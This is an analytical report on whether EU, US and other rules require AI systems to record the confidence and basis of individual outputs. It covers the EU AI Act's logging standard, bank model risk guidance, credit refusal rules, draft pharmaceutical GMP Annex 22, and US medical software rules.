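- **Automated monitoring:** adversarial attacks (inputs designed to fool the system), unwanted bias, out-of-domain inputs, model drift, and logging that makes model development auditable
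- **Human oversight:** manual interventions and audits.

Several of these would detect common causes of unreliable outputs. An outlier is an unusual value, such as a monthly income ten times higher than any other claimant's. An out-of-domain input is a kind of case the system was not built for, such as a claim from a self-employed person when all the training cases involved employees. Model drift usually means a model's performance has worsened because the world no longer resembles its training data.

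Claim 48213 might not set off any of these triggers, because the claimant's recorded income and type of claim were both ordinary. The problem was that the record was two years old. A system can also be unsure about a typical claim that falls close to the eligibility limit. A log of unusual inputs will therefore capture some doubtful outputs but miss many others.

A provider could add its own trigger for low confidence, such as a score below 0.70, because the draft mentions "threshold violations" as an example of what can prompt an entry. That would help the agency find weak refusals. If the system logged only low scores, though, the log would be less useful for checking calibration, because nobody could tell whether outputs with a score of 0.95 were right 95% of the time.

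The trigger for the outcome of a user's request may matter more than the other triggers. If it applies to every claim, the system will write an entry each time it returns a result, and the remaining question will be what the entry must contain.

### Required information and the duty to give reasons

Clause 8 separates required from recommended information, but only its headings are public. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an article from a German electrical engineering association, summarises the clause without saying which items are required and which are recommended. According to VDE, logs must capture details of errors, such as codes, messages and severity, and the system's responses, such as retries, fallbacks and escalation. They must also include context, including timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs.

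VDE's summary doesn't mention confidence, but this is weak evidence about the clause itself because a summary may leave things out. The emphasis on errors is more informative. The draft defines an error as a discrepancy between a computed value and the true one, which would include a wrongful refusal of housing benefit. But the housing system could not have detected in March that its answer was wrong, so it would have logged no error code or retry. Such records are better suited to software that crashes than to software that runs smoothly and gives a poor answer.

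Clause 5.8, which is public in full, is more useful to an auditor. Under this clause, the technical documentation "shall, as applicable" explain and justify the criteria for deciding which events are relevant and which of those to log. Clause 6.1 requires the organisation to consider risk in both decisions.

Suppose the housing system's provider knew from its tests that old or contradictory records made outputs much less reliable. It would struggle to justify criteria that ignored the age of the records. It could cite limited storage or privacy, but the clause requires it to justify those constraints too. A provider that had never tested the effect of old records would have an easier time, which unfortunately gives providers an incentive not to test. And because the duty is only to give reasons, a provider with a plausible explanation for leaving out confidence could satisfy it without logging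 any scores.

The same clause requires providers to justify the accuracy and precision of their timestamps, but it has no equivalent requirement for confidence figures. Clause 6.1 requires logs to represent events accurately, but a logged confidence of 0.62 meets that requirement if the model returned 0.62, even if the model is overconfident.

### The European draft's meaning of traceability

The free sample of prEN 18229-1 covers Clauses 1 to 5.1 and part of 5.2. Article 12 requires traceability but doesn't define it. The draft standard takes a general definition from the quality management standard and adds a note explaining what it means for Article 12.

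In the note, traceability means the ability to reconstruct from automatic logs "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning". The account is sufficient if an authority or the provider can verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and was operating within its intended purpose.

The refusal of claim 48213 could pass both tests. Version 4.1 was the version on the market, and the agency used it to assess housing claims, as the provider intended. The log could show all this without showing that the result was barely better than a coin toss. The note's tests cover whether the system functioned as sold, and a system can do so while producing an output that nobody should have relied on. The readers it mentions also reflect this focus on systems. They are authorities and providers, who supervise systems, and don't include the appeals officer who has to judge one refusal.

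The note can be read more broadly because the draft copies the Act's definition of "intended purpose", which includes the specific context and conditions of use that the provider sets out in its instructions. If the provider instructs agencies not to use income records more than a year old, using a two-year-old record arguably takes the claim outside the intended purpose. An authority could verify that only if the log showed the record's age. The same reasoning would apply if the instructions set a minimum confidence score.

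The note also doesn't cover everything in the draft. Clause 5.2 repeats the purposes in Article 12, including monitoring by the deployer, which is the strongest reason to log record dates or scores.

### Events, traceability levels and face recognition

The European draft defines an event broadly, as a change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that fails to occur. If the agency's income data stopped updating, the missing update would count as an event. Clause 5.1 also gives changes in data-quality measures and in "accuracy of AI predictions" as examples. Both relate to epistemic status, but mostly that of the system as a whole, since a change in accuracy shows up only across many predictions. Neither example requires anyone to keep confidence scores.

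Providers must also decide how much traceability their system needs based on the harm it could do. The free sample shows only the beginning of the table for this. The first question is whether any harm would be irreversible. If so, the provider must ensure that logs last until someone can identify and attribute the harm. A family that loses its home after a wrongful refusal may never get it back, so this rule could require keeping the housing log well beyond the Act's six-month minimum, though the log might not include the figure of 0.62.

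Clause 5.5 contains the detailed list of events. Its headings cover hazardous situations, possible substantial modifications, the provider's monitoring after sale and the deployer's monitoring in use. A heading in Clause 5.3 refers to continual reassessment of which events to log, so a provider that discovered the problem with old income records after launch might have to change what it logs.

For remote biometric identification, the subheadings in Clause 5.6 follow the four items on the Act's list, which does not include the match score. The text under those subheadings might add the score, since a rule about input data could easily cover how closely the image matched.

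A companion draft on human oversight could affect what officers see on their screens. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) gives 7 October 2026 as the end of its public comment period. If that standard required systems to display confidence, logging it would take much less extra work, because the system would already have to produce the figure.

### ISO's work on uncertainty

ISO also has a project, believed to be TS 25223, on uncertainty quantification for AI, or measuring how unsure a system is about its outputs. It could influence how providers calculate a confidence figure such as 0.62. Publication alone would not require anyone to log that figure, because ISO documents are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

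The European logging draft does not include the uncertainty document either. The only documents it lists that can form part of its requirements are the quality management standard, a risk management standard and ISO/IEC 24970. The November 2025 text of ISO/IEC 24970 has no such list. CEN and CENELEC would have to add the uncertainty document or their own rule on confidence before the logging standard required providers to follow either.

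## What does bank guidance on model risk say about recording uncertainty?

US bank regulators told banks to deal with the uncertainty of their models thirteen years before the EU adopted the AI Act. In April 2026 they replaced that guidance with a shorter text that omits nearly all of the material on uncertainty. They did not ask banks in either version to record how certain each output was. The strongest US duty covering individual decisions comes from credit law, which requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal and keep the information they used, but does not mention confidence.

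### How banks check their models

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, jointly issued *Guidance on Model Risk Management* in 2011. It is usually called SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many state banks, adopted the text with small changes in 2017 as *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

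In bank guidance, a model is a method that uses statistical, economic or similar theory to turn input data into quantitative estimates. One example is a program that estimates how likely a loan applicant is to fail to repay. Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on incorrect or misused outputs. The loan program might contain an error, or it might be accurate for salaried workers but inaccurate when a bank applies it to the self-employed.

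Banks were to control this risk through "effective challenge", critical analysis by people who are objective, know the subject and have enough standing in the bank to get a model changed. Much of that work happens in validation, the set of checks on whether a model performs as expected. Validators examine the design, monitor the model in use, and compare its outputs with what later happened, which the regulators call outcomes analysis.

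Like the AI Act's technical documentation, nearly all of this concerns the model as a whole.

### What the 2011 guidance asked of banks

The agencies assumed that every model is uncertain because it simplifies reality. They wanted a bank to be able to show that it understood the uncertainty in its models and was accounting for it.

Suppose a bank refuses personal loans to anyone whose chance of default is above 8%, and its model puts one applicant at 9%. Although that figure is a probability, it doesn't measure how reliable the model's estimate is. If the model also gives a range of 5% to 14%, the case for refusing her is much less clear than it looks from the 9% alone. Statisticians call such a range a confidence interval if the method used to calculate it captures the true value in a stated share of cases, often 95%.

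The 2011 guidance recommended ranges of this kind to signal uncertainty and avoid "spurious precision". It also recommended them in reports to decision makers, who often have different backgrounds from modelers. A report on expected loan losses might give separate figures for unemployment rates of 4%, 6% and 9%, so that managers could see how much the result depended on the assumption. Validators were to check that such reports contained suitable indicators of the model's performance and limits. If a bank could not validate a model before using it, it was supposed to tell users and senior managers. The agencies accepted that some uncertainty cannot be quantified and would have to be described in words.

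A bank that knew an estimate was uncertain could rely on it less, use a second model alongside it, or adjust the figure to be more cautious. For the loan applicant, a cautious adjustment would mean treating her as a 14% risk, which protects the bank and makes her refusal more certain. The agencies wrote the guidance to keep banks sound, so it has no equivalent of the appeals officer in the housing case, who would want to see the range because it might help the claimant.

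The guidance warned banks against relying too heavily on caution. Picking an extreme point in a range is no safeguard if the model's range is wrong.

### How close the old guidance came to individual outputs

The guidance did not require banks to log uncertainty. The agencies said a range "can be" useful, and they set no period for keeping one. A bank could have satisfied them with a validation report showing how wide the model's ranges usually were, without storing any applicant's range.

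Outcomes analysis did not require such a log either. Suppose a model forecasts that 3% of 10,000 loans will default within a year. If borrowers defaulted independently, chance alone would usually keep the number between about 267 and 333, though a realistic range would be wider because many borrowers default together in a recession. If 410 default, the bank should find out whether the model omits something important or handles some factor badly, or whether the result was just bad luck. The Basel back-testing of banks' daily loss forecasts follows the same principle. The FDIC text says, "The purpose is to test the model, not individual forecast values." A bank that kept the old applications could also rerun the model on them, so it would not need a log of the original forecasts.

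The passage on overrides came closest to describing an output-level record. An override happens when someone ignores, alters or reverses a model's output. A loan officer who approves the 9% applicant because she has just started a better-paid job has overridden the model. The agencies wanted banks to document overrides, evaluate the reasons for them and track how those cases turned out, because frequent or successful overrides suggest that the model needs work. To do this, a bank would probably have to record what the model returned, what the officer did instead and why. Those records would capture the officer's doubts about the output but not the model's uncertainty, and they would not cover cases where officers accepted a weak result.

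On evidential basis, the guidance told banks to verify that a model's input data remained accurate and complete, and suggested that a bank's inventory of models list the type and source of each model's inputs. An inventory could therefore show that a model used income data from payslips, but it would not show which payslip the bank had used for a particular applicant or how old it was.

### What the agencies dropped in 2026

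On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced the 2011 text with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. The two texts compare as follows.

| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Banks demonstrate that they understand it and account for it; ranges of outputs can signal it | One mention, in a warning about using a model beyond its intended purpose |
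| Reports to decision makers | Clear reports, with ranges of estimates for different inputs and assumptions | No equivalent passage; users "benefit from understanding and communicating limitations" |
| Outcomes analysis | Continuing comparison with outcomes, using several tests and usually intervals around the forecasts | Comparison with outcomes, in a form that suits the model; no mention of intervals |
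| Overrides | Banks document them, evaluate the reasons and track the results | No mention |
| Documentation | Detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand how it works, its limits and its key assumptions | A two-sentence passage on why "adequate" documentation helps |
| Periodic review | At least once a year | Timing depends on the model and its use |

The new text keeps much of the earlier guidance, including effective challenge, the three parts of validation, and back-testing as an example of outcomes analysis. Banks still have reason to document a model's design when they validate it, and to document changes they make to a model bought from a vendor. The new text also refers repeatedly to a model's limitations, and a bank that takes those seriously will often be dealing with uncertainty, even if it doesn't use that word.

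But a limitation is a general fact about a model, such as that it performs poorly for self-employed applicants, while a range belongs to a particular estimate. The 2011 text came closest to covering individual outputs in its passages on intervals, ranges in reports and overrides, none of which remain.

There is little sign that the regulators meant to drop the subject of uncertainty. They said the revision was meant to clarify principles and fit them to each bank's size and risks, and the new text is shorter on almost everything. At least part of the industry had been content with the old text. Six months before the revision, the Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a trade group, called it an effective foundation, while asking the government to clarify how it applied to AI. Many banks will presumably keep calculating ranges because their own risk managers want them, but if they stopped,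 an examiner would have no passage to point to.

The withdrawal also went beyond SR 11-7. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change to national banks, rescinded the agency's handbook booklet on model risk and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring models.

### How much force the new guidance has

The 2026 guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also be relevant to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models or do business that community banks usually don't. The Federal Reserve applied the old guidance to all the banks it supervised, in proportion to their size, and the FDIC generally expected it to be relevant to banks with at least $1 billion in assets.

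The agencies also state that the new guidance contains no enforceable standards and that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Examiners ordinarily use supervisory criticism to get banks to fix problems without imposing formal penalties. According to a footnote, regulators can still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) makes a slightly narrower promise, that non-compliance "alone" will not result in criticism.

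In practice, this changes when a regulator can intervene. Under the 2011 text, an examiner could have told a bank that its loan reports should show ranges before anything had gone wrong. Now the examiner would have to argue that ignoring uncertainty had made the bank's practices unsafe, which is much harder to argue about a report that merely leaves out ranges.

The 2011 text was guidance too, but banks had more reason to treat it as a rule. It referred throughout to what banks "should" do and to supervisory expectations. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the text counted as a rule under the Congressional Review Act, according to *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker.

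Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October 2026 the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, arguing that the policies could obstruct oversight of risks from AI. Scrapping them would give examiners more freedom to raise poor handling of uncertainty, but would not restore the 2011 passages.

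### Generative AI and the promised request for information

The 2026 guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI, because the agencies consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". It covers other kinds of AI, such as a machine-learning model that a large bank uses to predict defaults.

The guidance can cover only part of a single decision. Suppose a language model reads the applicant's payslips, works out a monthly income and passes it to the default model. The guidance covers the default model but not the language model's step, which is the most likely to contain a misread or invented figure. For tools it does not cover, the guidance leaves banks to choose controls through their general risk management. In a speech the Federal Reserve published in May 2026, Vice Chair Michelle Bowman likewise looked to other risk-management practices to support the use of generative and agentic AI.

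The excluded area may well grow. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), a law firm's commentary, quotes the OCC as expecting that banks may expand their use of both technologies for "material financial decisions". The OCC report also lists a lack of explainability and unsettled validation methods among the problems.

In April the agencies promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" about model risk management and banks' use of AI, including the generative and agentic kinds. Such a request collects views and creates no rules, though Goodwin read it as a sign that formal guidance would follow. In June The Daily Record (2026) still described it as planned, and it does not appear to have come out since. Its announced subject leaves room for questions about uncertainty or logging, but nothing the agencies have announced commits them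 to asking any. (The CFPB's *Request for Information and Comment on Financial Institutions' Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which five agencies issued in 2021, is an earlier and separate exercise.)

*Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported in October that three US regulators were questioning banks about advanced AI. The questions it describes concern Chinese technology, the use of agents in cyber defence and whether banks can control increasingly autonomous systems. These concerns have little to do with how certain an output was.

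The closest thing to guidance on generative AI in US banking is now the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for bank examiners. The OCC now uses "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", following an executive order. The OCC (2026) says the framework is more applicable to generative and agentic systems because the April guidance covers other systems. One of its sixteen components is "Documentation & Auditability". Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure grow, so a simple agent that can move money may deserve more attention than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

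Some of the guidance is relevant to records of individual outputs. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), banks may extend their data governance to the prompts, outputs and logs that a system creates, and may monitor both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm.

However, Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework sets no expectations for banks and that the OCC does not expect them to assess themselves against it. An examiner may ask to see a loan-processing agent's logs, but a bank with no logs, or with logs that lack confidence figures, would not have breached the framework.

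### The UK, Canada and Singapore

Britain's guidance is closer to the American text of 2011. Since May 2024, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises UK banks, has applied its supervisory statement SS1/23 to banks permitted to calculate capital with their own models. The PRA expects these banks to have a documented process for adjusting a model's output when the model does not adequately reflect risks and uncertainties. If a bank raised the applicant's 9% to 12% because the model had never seen a recession, the process should record the change and the reason for it, though banks would more often adjust a whole portfolio. The PRA's definition of a model also allows qualitative outputs, so it can cover a language model more easily than the American definition, which requires a quantitative estimate.

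Canada has taken the opposite approach to the United States on scope. The final version of Guideline E-23, which the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published in September 2025, explicitly includes AI and machine learning and applies to all federally regulated financial institutions from 1 May 2027. It covers each model from design through review, deployment and monitoring to retirement. This gives a bank several occasions to record how uncertain a model is, but they do not recur with each loan.

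The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025. The draft covered generative AI and AI agents, and asked institutions to keep an inventory of their AI, assess how much each use matters, and apply proportionate controls in areas such as data, explainability, human oversight and monitoring. Under the draft, whose final wording may differ, a bank would have to consider whether staff can understand an output well enough to oversee it but, as under Article 14 of the AI Act, nobody would have to log what those staff saw.

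So excluding generative AI is an American choice, not a general feature of bank regulation. Guidance in all four countries focuses on the model more than on individual outputs.

### Reasons for refusing credit

US credit law has required records about individual decisions for decades. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, applies to lenders of every size and makes no exception for generative AI. A lender that refuses a completed application must normally notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving it, and must either give the specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them.

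The reasons must be the principal ones, and the official commentary says they must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The regulation expressly bars a lender from citing only its internal standards or the applicant's failure to reach the qualifying score. For the applicant at 9%, "your estimated risk was too high" would therefore be inadequate, but "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" would be acceptable if income was a principal reason.

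The lender must also keep the application, the information used to evaluate it, the notice and the statement of reasons. It must generally keep these for 25 months after notifying the applicant for consumer credit, and usually for 12 months for business credit. The AI Act's minimum for logs is six months. If the housing claimant had been a refused borrower, the two-year-old income record would still have been on file when she complained six months later, because the lender had used it to evaluate her application.

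These duties cover evidential basis, but imperfectly. "Income insufficient" identifies the factor without revealing that the income figure was out of date, so the applicant might not realise there was anything to challenge. An examiner with access to the retained file could find out, but would have to read the documents one by one, because Regulation B does not require a lender to record the age of each item in a searchable field. With a complex model, it is also hard to establish which factors drove the score.

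A lender does not have to tell a refused applicant how uncertain the model's estimate was. If the estimate was 9%, the lender owes her the same notice whether the range around it was 8.5% to 9.5% or 5% to 14%, and it has no duty to calculate a range. If the model did produce a range and a loan officer used it in deciding, the range would probably count as information used to evaluate the application, and the lender would have to keep it with the rest of that information. A lender that never showed the range to anyone could more easily argue that it had nothing to keep.

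## Which rules in medicine and laboratories already ask for confidence or basis?

A draft EU text on making medicines comes closer to expressly requiring confidence to be logged than the AI Act or any bank guidance, but only for the testing of a model. The international standard for testing laboratories has the strongest requirement among rules already in use. It requires a laboratory to report the uncertainty of a particular result whenever that affects what the result means. Two sets of US rules on medical software deal mainly with the basis for an output.

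| Rule | What it covers | Record it creates | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft Annex 22 (EU) | Confidence and contributing features | One entry per test case, none per output in daily use | Medicines inspectors |
| Clinical decision software test (US) | Basis of each recommendation | None | Nobody routinely |
| Source attributes (US; removal proposed in December 2025) | How developers built and tested a predictive tool | One description per tool | Certification bodies |
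| ISO/IEC 17025 (international) | Uncertainty of a measurement | One entry per result | Accreditation bodies |

### The wording of draft Annex 22

Companies that make medicines for the EU must follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), a body of rules on how to produce medicines of consistent quality. *Annex 22*, which went out for consultation in July 2025, would add rules for AI. It comes from the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), through which medicines inspectorates in many countries align their rules. According to the European Commission, PIC/S drafted the text with a working group of inspectors at the European Medicines Agency (EMA).

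The draft covers AI models in "critical" uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Under Section 9.1, the system should, where applicable, log the model's confidence score for each prediction or classification. Under Section 9.2, a model should have a threshold so that it gives an answer only when suitable. If the score is very low, the manufacturer should consider having the model return "undecided". Under Section 8, the system should record the basis for a result, meaning the features that contributed to it, and someone should review those features before approving the test results.

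Nearly every duty in the draft uses the word "should", which would mark a recommendation in an ISO standard, but manufacturers have to take it more seriously here. *Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing* (2026), a paper from IFPMA, the international trade body for research-based drug companies, describes the EU annexes as regulation and not just guidance, and notes that other countries may adopt them through PIC/S.

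But neither logging duty covers a model in daily use, because Section 9.1 begins "When testing a model" and Section 8.1 begins "During testing".

The draft is better read narrowly, as asking for confidence to be logged only in testing. Section 10 lists separate duties for models in operation, including monitoring and change control, and logging confidence is not among them. One could argue for a broader reading, because the threshold in Section 9.2 is not limited to testing. A model can't apply a threshold in daily use without calculating a score each time, so logging the score would take little extra work.

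Some commentary already leaves out the limits on what the text requires. An article by a software company's director in European Pharmaceutical Review discusses confidence logging under the heading of change control and tells manufacturers to check whether they are "already" logging scores. *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026), a trade-press analysis, describes thresholds that "force" an undecided flag, although under Section 9.2 manufacturers are only told to consider one. Some companies may therefore log more than the text requires.

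### A tablet-inspection line under the draft

Suppose a factory wants to use a camera and a machine-learning model to inspect tablets and reject those with chips, cracks or stains. IFPMA explains that older inspection software for injectable medicines often rejects good products, and that deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, can reduce this waste. The AI Act's logging rule would probably not apply to the tablet line, since medicines are not among the products in its Annex I and factory inspection is not among the uses in Annex III.

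Before testing, an expert in the process defines what the model is for, which defects it will encounter and how well it must perform. The model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the factory needs to know how often its human inspectors make mistakes. The factory then assembles tablet photographs that nobody used to develop the model, and has the correct answers verified, perhaps by several experts.

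Say the test set has 10,000 tablets and the model classifies 9,900 correctly. Because the system logs a confidence score for each one, the factory can break down the 100 errors:

| Confidence | Tablets | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or above | 9,400 | 9 |
| 0.80 to 0.94 | 400 | 21 |
| Below 0.80 | 200 | 70 |

With a threshold of 0.80, the model would return "undecided" for 200 tablets and make 30 errors on the other 9,800, an error rate of about 0.3% instead of 1%. People would then have to inspect 2% of tablets, or 20,000 in a run of a million. The factory would also want to count wrong acceptances separately, since a patient might swallow a defective tablet, while a wrong rejection only wastes a good one.

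The record of features, by contrast, shows what influenced a result. Suppose the system correctly rejects two chipped tablets and produces a heat map for each, an image that highlights the areas that most influenced the result. One map highlights the chip, but the other highlights a reflection from the conveyor belt. Both rejections would count as successes in an accuracy figure, but if the second heat map is accurate, a reviewer under Section 8.2 should ask whether the model has learned to detect reflections.

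The factory must keep all the test documentation, including the test data and, where relevant, the tablets themselves. Years later, an inspector could compare the model's scores with the correct answers and judge whether 0.80 was a sensible threshold. These records capture the confidence and basis of each test output, but the test outputs never affected a patient.

A pharmacist might complain about a cracked tablet six months after the line goes live. The draft would not have required the factory to log that tablet's score or heat map. Without those records, an investigator would know only that the score was at least 0.80, assuming the threshold was in force.

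As with the housing claim, a rerun might recover the figure. The draft covers only static models, which do not change during use, and deterministic ones, which always return the same output for the same input. It also requires controls to detect unauthorised changes. But a rerun needs the original photograph, and the draft does not require the factory to keep a photograph of every tablet it inspects in production.

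Logged scores would also help with monitoring. Under Section 10.3, the factory should regularly check the model's performance to detect changes such as deteriorating light. To measure accuracy, people have to re-inspect a sample of tablets. If typical scores fell from 0.97 to 0.85 as a lamp dimmed, a log could reveal the problem earlier and with less work. A count of "undecided" results would not show the change because 0.85 is still above the threshold.

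### When a person makes the final decision

Only Section 10.5 of the draft provides for records about outputs in daily use. It applies when the model only advises a human operator and the manufacturer has therefore tested it less thoroughly. The manufacturer should then keep records of the process, which may involve a person reviewing every output. The draft does not specify what those records should contain, so a list of approvals might be enough.

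Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, a November 2026 column by a compliance adviser, describes a case in which human approval didn't catch an AI tool's errors. A drug company used the tool to classify the risk of deviations, which are departures from its manufacturing procedures. Quality staff approved each classification, and each one looked reasonable. A periodic review then compared the company's sites and found that the tool had never rated a deviation at one of them as high-risk. The model had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. When the tool couldn't find familiar words such as "sterile", it rated events as low or medium risk, including some that should have been high.

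A record of contributing features might have exposed this sooner, because a reviewer would have seen that the packaging site's ratings depended on missing words. A confidence score might not have helped, since a model can assign high confidence to wrong answers in cases unlike those it learned from. Somebody found the problem by comparing a few months of existing records, so the company could have found it earlier without any new field.

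ISPE (2025), the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering, considered Section 10.5 too prescriptive. It proposed that the level of review should depend on the risk, and suggested that software could flag anomalies so that experts review outputs only when necessary. Its only specific comment on Sections 8 and 9 was a rewording of the confidence clause, which would keep the duty to log scores during testing but limit it to models "used for classification". ISPE regarded this as resolving an ambiguity, because a classification is a kind of prediction. But the change might also exclude models that predict a number, such as the yield of a batch, where confidence would naturally be expressed as a range.

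### Language models and the search for a final text

The draft excludes generative AI and large language models from its scope and provides that manufacturers should not use them in critical applications. The stated reason is that their outputs are "probabilistic", meaning that the same input might produce different outputs. A deterministic model can also output probabilities. The tablet model's score of 0.97 is a probability, but the same photograph always gets that score. A language model typically picks each word partly at random, so its answer in a test is weaker evidence of what it will answer next time.

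Drapeau argues that variation is the smaller problem, since drug companies already control variable processes such as tests on living cells. The confidence and explanation clauses are harder to apply. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and it can assign high probabilities to the words of a fluent but false sentence. Its explanation of an answer is also generated text and may not describe how it reached the answer. Manufacturers also often can't inspect the training data or prevent the supplier from changing the model.

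EMA received about 1,300 comments on the draft, according to its notes of a February 2026 meeting with industry (EMA, 2026). The main complaint was about banning a technology by name. ISPE argued that manufacturers should be able to use generative and continuously learning models in critical work if they evaluate them rigorously. It also objected to sorting every use into "critical" or "non-critical", because risk comes in degrees, and pointed out that the draft never defines "direct impact". IFPMA called the draft very prescriptive and restrictive.

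ISPE suggested that for advanced models, measures such as uncertainty quantification and the Brier score would show reliability better than ordinary accuracy measures. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability that an output is right and the outcome, counted as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. An output with confidence 0.62 has a squared difference of 0.14 if it is right and 0.38 if it is wrong, so a lower score is better. Calculating the score requires a record of each output's confidence.

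EMA had finished reviewing the comments by April 2026, according to *European GMP Regulations* (Paris, 2026), a report from an industry conference. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the inspectors' working group, said in BioProcess Online's *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (2026) that the drafters had to decide whether to stop sorting models by type and instead consider their impact on products and patients and how manufacturers could reduce the risks.

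EMA held a workshop on that question on 30 June and 1 July 2026, with an open day for experts and a closed day for the drafting group. Its event page, *Good manufacturing practice*, lists the questions, several of which concern guardrails, the controls placed around a model to catch or block bad outputs. EMA asked how reliably guardrails can prevent invented data, what should happen when they fail or detect uncertainty, and whether they are good enough for auditing and traceability. It also asked whether some critical decisions are unsuitable for generative AI whatever the safeguards. In the listed questions, EMA did not directly ask whether a system in daily use should log its confidence, though a guardrail that detects uncertainty and alerts a person would need some measure of it. Speakers from three industry associations were due to lead all six topics, according to EMA's *Draft agenda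 Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026), so the drafting group probably heard the case for loosening the rules in more detail than the case against.

Annex 22 still has no final text. In February, EMA expected to publish one by the end of 2026, but its *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, put publication in early 2027. Pharmaceutical Online described the annex as a consultation draft on 4 November.

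If the final version allows language models, the phrase "where applicable" in the confidence clause will matter much more. Most image classifiers routinely produce a confidence score. A manufacturer using a language model could argue that the model produces no meaningful score to log, and the clause would then exempt the systems whose certainty is hardest to judge. EMA could prevent this by allowing such models in critical work only with some tested measure of uncertainty.

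### US software that advises clinicians

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much medical software as a device, which can mean a review before sale. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software only if health professionals can independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that the developer does not intend them to rely primarily on those recommendations. The software must also work with medical information, support professionals' decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease, and not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.

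A program might recommend a blood thinner for a patient with an irregular heartbeat. If it displays her age, her earlier stroke and the clinical guideline that links them to the drug, her doctor can check each step. If it bases the recommendation on patterns in a million other patients' records and displays only "start blood thinner", the doctor can accept or reject the advice but can't review its basis.

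The FDA's 2022 guidance on the exemption recommended that developers describe the program's logic and the data behind it in plain language, and point out relevant gaps, such as missing or unexpected patient data. With a similar warning, the officer in the earlier housing claim example would have learned that the income record was two years old.

The same guidance gave developers a reason to avoid numbers, because the FDA treated software that gave a risk score for a specific disease as outside the exemption. In the FDA's view, such a score went beyond supporting the clinician's own judgement. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed the guidance for some software, including programs that offer a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate. It could not remove the fourth condition, which is in the statute.

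This test concerns individual outputs, since the doctor must be able to review the basis of each recommendation. The exemption does not require anyone to keep what the software displayed, though other rules may require the hospital to keep notes of the treatment. The program can show the patient's age, the stroke and the guideline on a screen that disappears when the doctor closes it.

No one routinely inspects a program that meets the exemption's conditions. Because it is not legally a device, the FDA does not review it before sale or inspect its developer as a device maker. The agency can dispute a developer's claim to the exemption, but usually only after something draws its attention to the product.

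### Source attributes in US health records

Most US hospitals and clinics use electronic health-record software certified under a federal programme, partly because some government payments depend on it. A 2024 rule, HTI-1, added requirements for predictive tools, such as models that estimate a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. From January 2025, certified software had to let users see "source attributes", plain-language facts about how a developer built and tested the tool.

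The rule lists 31 attributes for predictive tools. They include the tool's purpose, uses the developer warns against, its training data, how well those data represent different groups of patients, the results of tests on outside data, and how often the developer updates the tool. One attribute is the type of output, such as a prediction, classification or recommendation. This is close to a label for the kind of claim, but it applies to everything the tool produces rather than to individual statements.

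All of this describes the tool as a whole, so a doctor who sees a sepsis risk of 30% can find out how accurate the tool was in testing, but not whether this estimate rests on a blood test from an hour ago or last week. The duty to supply the information for a tool falls mainly on the record-software company, and only when it provides the tool itself. If a hospital adds a tool from another firm, the software must have somewhere to store the attributes, but they may be blank.

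HTI-1 did include one record of individual events. For decision support based on published evidence, such as an alert about two drugs that interact, certified software must let users give feedback and be able to export it with the alert, the action taken, the user, the date and the place. An auditor could learn from this that doctors override a particular alert nine times out of ten. The export need not include confidence, and the provision does not cover predictive tools, for which confidence would be more useful.

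Private certification bodies authorised by the government check the software and can investigate it once it is in use. They check whether the attributes are present and available to users, which is much easier than checking whether a developer has described its training data accurately.

In December 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services proposed removing the source-attribute requirements, which it called "model cards", as part of HTI-5, a package of cuts to certification. If the department adopts this change, software companies could still publish the information, but users could no longer rely on a certification rule when asking for it.

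### Measurement uncertainty in laboratories

ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for laboratories that test samples or calibrate instruments. It is voluntary, but laws and contracts often require it. EU law, for example, generally requires laboratories that do official food testing to be accredited under it. The current edition dates from 2017.

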